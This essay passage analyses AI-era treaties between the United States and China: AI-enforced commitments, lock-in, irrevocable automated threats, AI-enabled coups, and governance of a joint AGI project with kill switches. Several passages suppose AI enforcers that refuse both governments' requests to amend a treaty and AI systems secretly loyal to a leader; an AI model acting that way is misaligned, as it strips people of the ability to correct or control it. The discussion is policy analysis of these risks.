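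Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. In September 2026, for example, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. That is also a commitment problem, and a reliable count of chips might ease it.

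In a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum post that introduced Moorhouse's paper, a reader named OscarD proposed instead that the United States and China build a single "consensus" superintelligence together and that each have some influence over its decisions. The two countries might also agree on a process of moral reflection and let the AI act on the results. Each government presumably believes that its own values are right, so each could expect the process to favour its side. OscarD argues that a joint superintelligence would avoid wars and threats between two rival blocs in space, and would also solve the enforcement problem, since the two countries might have needed a joint AI to police any other deal.

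The researcher Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this much, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus that people knew how to make it safely. A halt would require less of them at first, because they would have to monitor each other's chips and research, whereas OscarD's plan requires them to verify the values of a system more powerful than either country, with no rival system left to correct a mistake. But if the countries still mean to build superintelligence one day, a halt only postpones that task. Dickens accepts that they would then want a global agreement on what it should do.

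## Agreements that last too long or serve too few

A bad treaty may become harder to escape as AI systems get better at enforcing treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "commitment technology", their name for AI systems that bind people or states to what they have agreed or threatened, among the ways an intelligence explosion could cause lock-in. Lock-in means fixing values, rules or a distribution of power so firmly that later people cannot change them. They warn that an AI-enforced treaty could persist even if both parties came to regret it.

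Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can end any treaty at any time if all the parties agree. Two rivals might want an enforcer that would hold them to a treaty even if both asked to end it, because each would fear that the other could one day extort its consent. If the enforcer released them from an even split whenever both governments asked, a state that had pulled ahead could threaten or bribe its rival's leaders into asking. Refusing such requests protects the weaker side, but it also stops both sides from correcting a mistake.

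Suppose the United States and China agreed to treat all AI systems as property, and built an enforcer to stop any country from giving them rights. If scientists later found that some of these systems could suffer, both governments might want to change the rule, but the enforcer would stop them.

### How an AI-run institution could last

Rulers have tried to make their institutions permanent, but they died, their successors disagreed with them, or rivals overthrew what they had built. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these obstacles. An institution could store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, and delegate all its essential work to AI systems that shared those goals. In a hard case, it could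 run a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values could not have drifted, and let it decide.

The institution could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of fifteen about once in 30,000 cases. But voting doesn't correct a flaw that all the copies share. Wei Dai, commenting on the paper, imagined an AI finding a mistaken argument that convinces every AI in its civilisation because they all share a weakness in how they reason. The civilisation would then abandon its original aim without noticing. Finnveden broadly agreed. An enforcer could therefore preserve a treaty's text and still come to interpret it differently from how its signatories meant it.

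In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill applies the idea to treaties. Two countries would give an AGI the goal of enforcing their agreement and design all their military and police robots to obey it. They would reload the original AGI from time to time to check that its successors had not changed. MacAskill compares reloading it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

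Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them. They also assume that people will learn to give AI systems the goals people intend. Their argument for lifespans of millions of years further requires that nobody outside the institution is strong enough to overthrow it. Most treaties would not meet this condition, but one between the two strongest powers might.

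Lock-in could also happen gradually. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. This works only if each step is safer than the one before. Ten such steps would span 10,230 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be 35%. If the risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved with each step, the chance would be about 81%.

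### Threats that nobody can withdraw

A state could also bind itself without anyone else's agreement. Machines that retaliate automatically might deter an attack, but a state could use the same technology for blackmail. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that engineered pathogens would be most useful to blackmailers reckless enough to release them, since a group that values many lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. If a government could hand the decision to an AI system it could not overrule, the threat would become credible.

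Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would leave each of them with 10. If neither makes a threat, they split the territory evenly. If only A binds itself to fight unless it gets 80, B does better to accept 20. If both bind themselves, they go to war. If a state cannot tell whether its rival has already bound itself, but puts the chance below 75%, it gains on average by binding itself. Two governments could both take that gamble and end up in a war that neither could call off.

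A treaty could ban blackmail of this kind while allowing deterrence, since deterrence is a threat to respond to an attack rather than to punish a refusal. However, states would have to agree on what counted as an attack, and they would have to sign before anyone had made an irrevocable demand.

### Bargains between rulers

Some agreements benefit the leaders who sign them but harm the people they rule. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to act together against revolutions in other states, and the next year an Austrian army overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. Such bargains used to weaken as rulers died. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that future rulers might live indefinitely, or leave power to AI systems that closely imitate them.

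It can be hard to tell a bargain like this from a useful peace treaty. For example, China might let the United States keep its lead in return for a promise to share power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill adds that China might accept because an American victory could otherwise dismantle the Chinese Communist Party. Such a deal could prevent a dangerous race. But if AI systems enforced the promise indefinitely, it might also help keep the party in power over more than a billion people who had no say in the deal.

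The forces that could uphold a treaty could also make rulers less dependent on their people. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators now need soldiers, police and officials, who can abandon them. A treaty that stopped a country's drones from attacking its neighbour would not stop them from firing on protesters at home. According to MacAskill's summary, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems might be loyal to a leader rather than to institutions, that such loyalties might be undetectable, and that a small group might gain sole access to AI capable of planning a coup.

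Conspirators also struggle to make credible commitments to each other. A general who helps someone seize power has little reason to trust the promised reward, and any plotter might inform on the rest. Sealed negotiations and automatic enforcement could help with both problems. They could also help cartels. Companies that secretly agree to raise prices cannot sue a member that undercuts them, but a confidential AI auditor could check everyone's sales. In its sketches of coordination tools, Forethought expects the same tools to help the rest of society organise against such schemes. This seems plausible only if the public gets the tools at about the same time as the conspirators.

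MacAskill recommends requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it. Countries could write such rules into a treaty and inspect each other's forces for compliance, although a ruler planning a coup would have strong reason not to sign.

Moorhouse responds to worries about concentrated power by arguing that without a deal, one state might dominate everyone. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic, and would face little pressure to listen to criticism. Even two autocracies might be better than one global dictator. But a deal between states divides power only between their governments, so how widely power is spread depends on how those governments share it at home.

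### How long a treaty should last

An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty. In the 2026 paper for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests a first deal could cover only the resources states are likely to use within about 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. MacAskill similarly wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people reauthorise them. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements that helped attract countries other than the United States. Permanent agreements replaced them nine years later.

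But a deadline can undermine cooperation long before it arrives. In the earlier example of two states growing in step, a state that cheats gains 3 at once but loses 3 in every later year. In the last year of a 20-year treaty, there is no later cooperation to lose. If both sides expect the treaty to fail in year 20, neither has a reason to keep it in year 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments may not reason so strictly, but Moorhouse worries that they would race for a better bargaining position before the treaty expired.

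Even without a race, one side may be stronger when the treaty ends. A calculation based on Moorhouse's model shows that the resulting loss depends on how much stronger that side is. A permanent even split gives each side 5,000 units. Suppose instead that the two sides renegotiate when one has a 90% chance of winning a race, and that they divide the surplus equally. The stronger side would get about 6,990 units and the weaker about 3,010. A state equally likely to be either would value this prospect as much as a guaranteed 4,590 units, only 8% less than the permanent split. If the stronger side's chance of winning were 99%, the prospect would be worth only about 2,050 units.

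The Antarctic Treaty avoided the problem of a deadline because it has no expiry date. Any of its main members has been able to call a review conference since 1991, but none has, and the treaty remains in force. AI powers could also let their treaty continue by default, or extend it every five years so that it always had at least 15 years left to run. However, no member could have used Antarctica to overpower the others, so they had little reason to race.

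Permanent terms would remove the deadline but bind people who knew far more than the signatories. As MacAskill recounts, Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Even that might be too long during an intelligence explosion. If change came at ten times the historical speed, a 30-year treaty would cover three centuries' worth of it. MacAskill suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead, but a state could then escape early by running more computers.

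Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resistant to every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Two powers could, for example, permanently ban attacks on each other but let their legislatures revise the division of space resources every ten years. The permanent ban would give the weaker side some protection during each renegotiation.

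### Correcting a bad deal

Moorhouse's other safeguards are mainly for private deals, in which people might sign away future wealth without understanding its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Moorhouse notes that most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and that a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

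The parties to a deal could agree in advance to cancel it if a chosen future AI model judged that they had made a serious mistake. The model would have to judge them only on what they could have known at the time. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but has not made a mistake. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or through a mistake, and Moorhouse thinks AI could make broader protections workable.

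This would be riskier between great powers, because anyone who could influence the model could cancel the treaty. If one state had become dominant by then, cancellation might leave the other with nothing. The treaty would need to specify what follows cancellation, such as new talks during which both sides keep their existing territory and resources.

Moorhouse also suggests capping what people can stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. He does not apply this cap to the model of the United States and China, but it would work surprisingly well there. Suppose each side guarantees the other 500 of the 10,000 units, and the winner of the race takes the remaining 9,000. At even odds, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 without one. Because utility is logarithmic, the deal provides almost 80% of the utility gain from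 an even split.

A capped deal would also be easier to enforce. The winner would give up 500 units instead of 5,000 by keeping its promise, so a penalty of just over 5% of its winnings would deter a breach. But the winner would still control 95% of everything, so the deal would save the loser from ruin without preventing one state from dominating the world.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the post by Forethought and finm, proposed leaving even more open. If future AI systems could judge whether a deal was badly conceived, the parties might agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to work out the terms. For example, the United States and China might agree that both should benefit and neither should dominate, without naming any percentages. They would then be less likely to lock in a crude formula. But fairness is much harder for inspectors to check than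 whether a state has taken more than half of a resource. The stronger side would also want to choose who interprets the principles, so the two powers would still have to settle that question early.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse described. If so, that is another reason to keep the first agreements narrow.

### A convention at the start of the intelligence explosion

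In January 2026 MacAskill sketched a way for governments to postpone many of these decisions until they knew more, without waiting too long. Experts would first define a threshold for the start of the intelligence explosion. They would use technical tests, investment figures and economic indicators as guides, but a panel would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and while rivals can still put pressure on the leading country. He also wants it to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help them deliberate.

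The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel announced that AI had crossed the threshold. It would use the month to hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own development and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. MacAskill thinks the most important participants would be the United States, China and some European countries.

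The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers. Besides limits on AI itself, MacAskill's list includes:

- resources in space and the oceans
- new weapons of mass destruction
- protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police
- people's economic power once machines can do their jobs
- the rights, if any, of digital beings

MacAskill accepts that the United States would probably need to have the final say for the plan to be politically feasible. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when many countries joined but the United States wrote most of the charter. Other governments would therefore be heard but would not have equal power, and people living under governments that refused to pause would have no official delegates.

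AI enforcement plays a small part in this plan. AI would advise the delegates, and inspectors might use it to check the pause, but diplomats could hold the convention without treaty bots or automated armies. However, the United States might soon become strong enough to ignore what it signed. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the delegates could require countries to develop AI together from then on. Keeping its word would depend on goodwill, and joint development would require another agreement that somebody has to enforce.

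A month seems very short for so much work. The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 lasted almost four months. The San Francisco conference that finished the UN Charter took two months, although it started from a draft. Negotiations for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that AI advice might not shorten the talks much. Signed treaties would also need ratification, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

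MacAskill expects governments and think tanks to prepare drafts beforehand if they know the convention is coming, and says the delegates could extend the convention. With good drafts, a month might be enough to settle the main principles, or to agree on temporary bans such as one on seizing resources in space. A longer pause would be harder for the United States to accept if its lead over China were only a few months.

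### Who would control a joint AI project

If countries developed AI together, the question of who holds power would arise within a single organisation. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes nine founding countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands. China could join later but would not be a founder. One of the project's main aims is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence.

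The United States would still hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it without the consent of two-thirds of them.

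In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill conceded a "huge tension" between such a project and the aim of avoiding concentrated power. He defends the project on the grounds that the likely alternative is one run by the United States alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian during this period, but five are unlikely to do so together, and each would want the AI to refuse to help with a coup in any of the others.

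If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be only a 0.03% chance that all of them did, but a 67% chance that at least one did. If the United States holds most of the votes in a project, a coup there would threaten the project much more than a coup in New Zealand. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because the same AI systems could tempt leaders in every member country to seize power.

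MacAskill's draft treaty is temporary too. Its members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If the kill switches and encryption had failed by then, the other members would have little left to bargain with.
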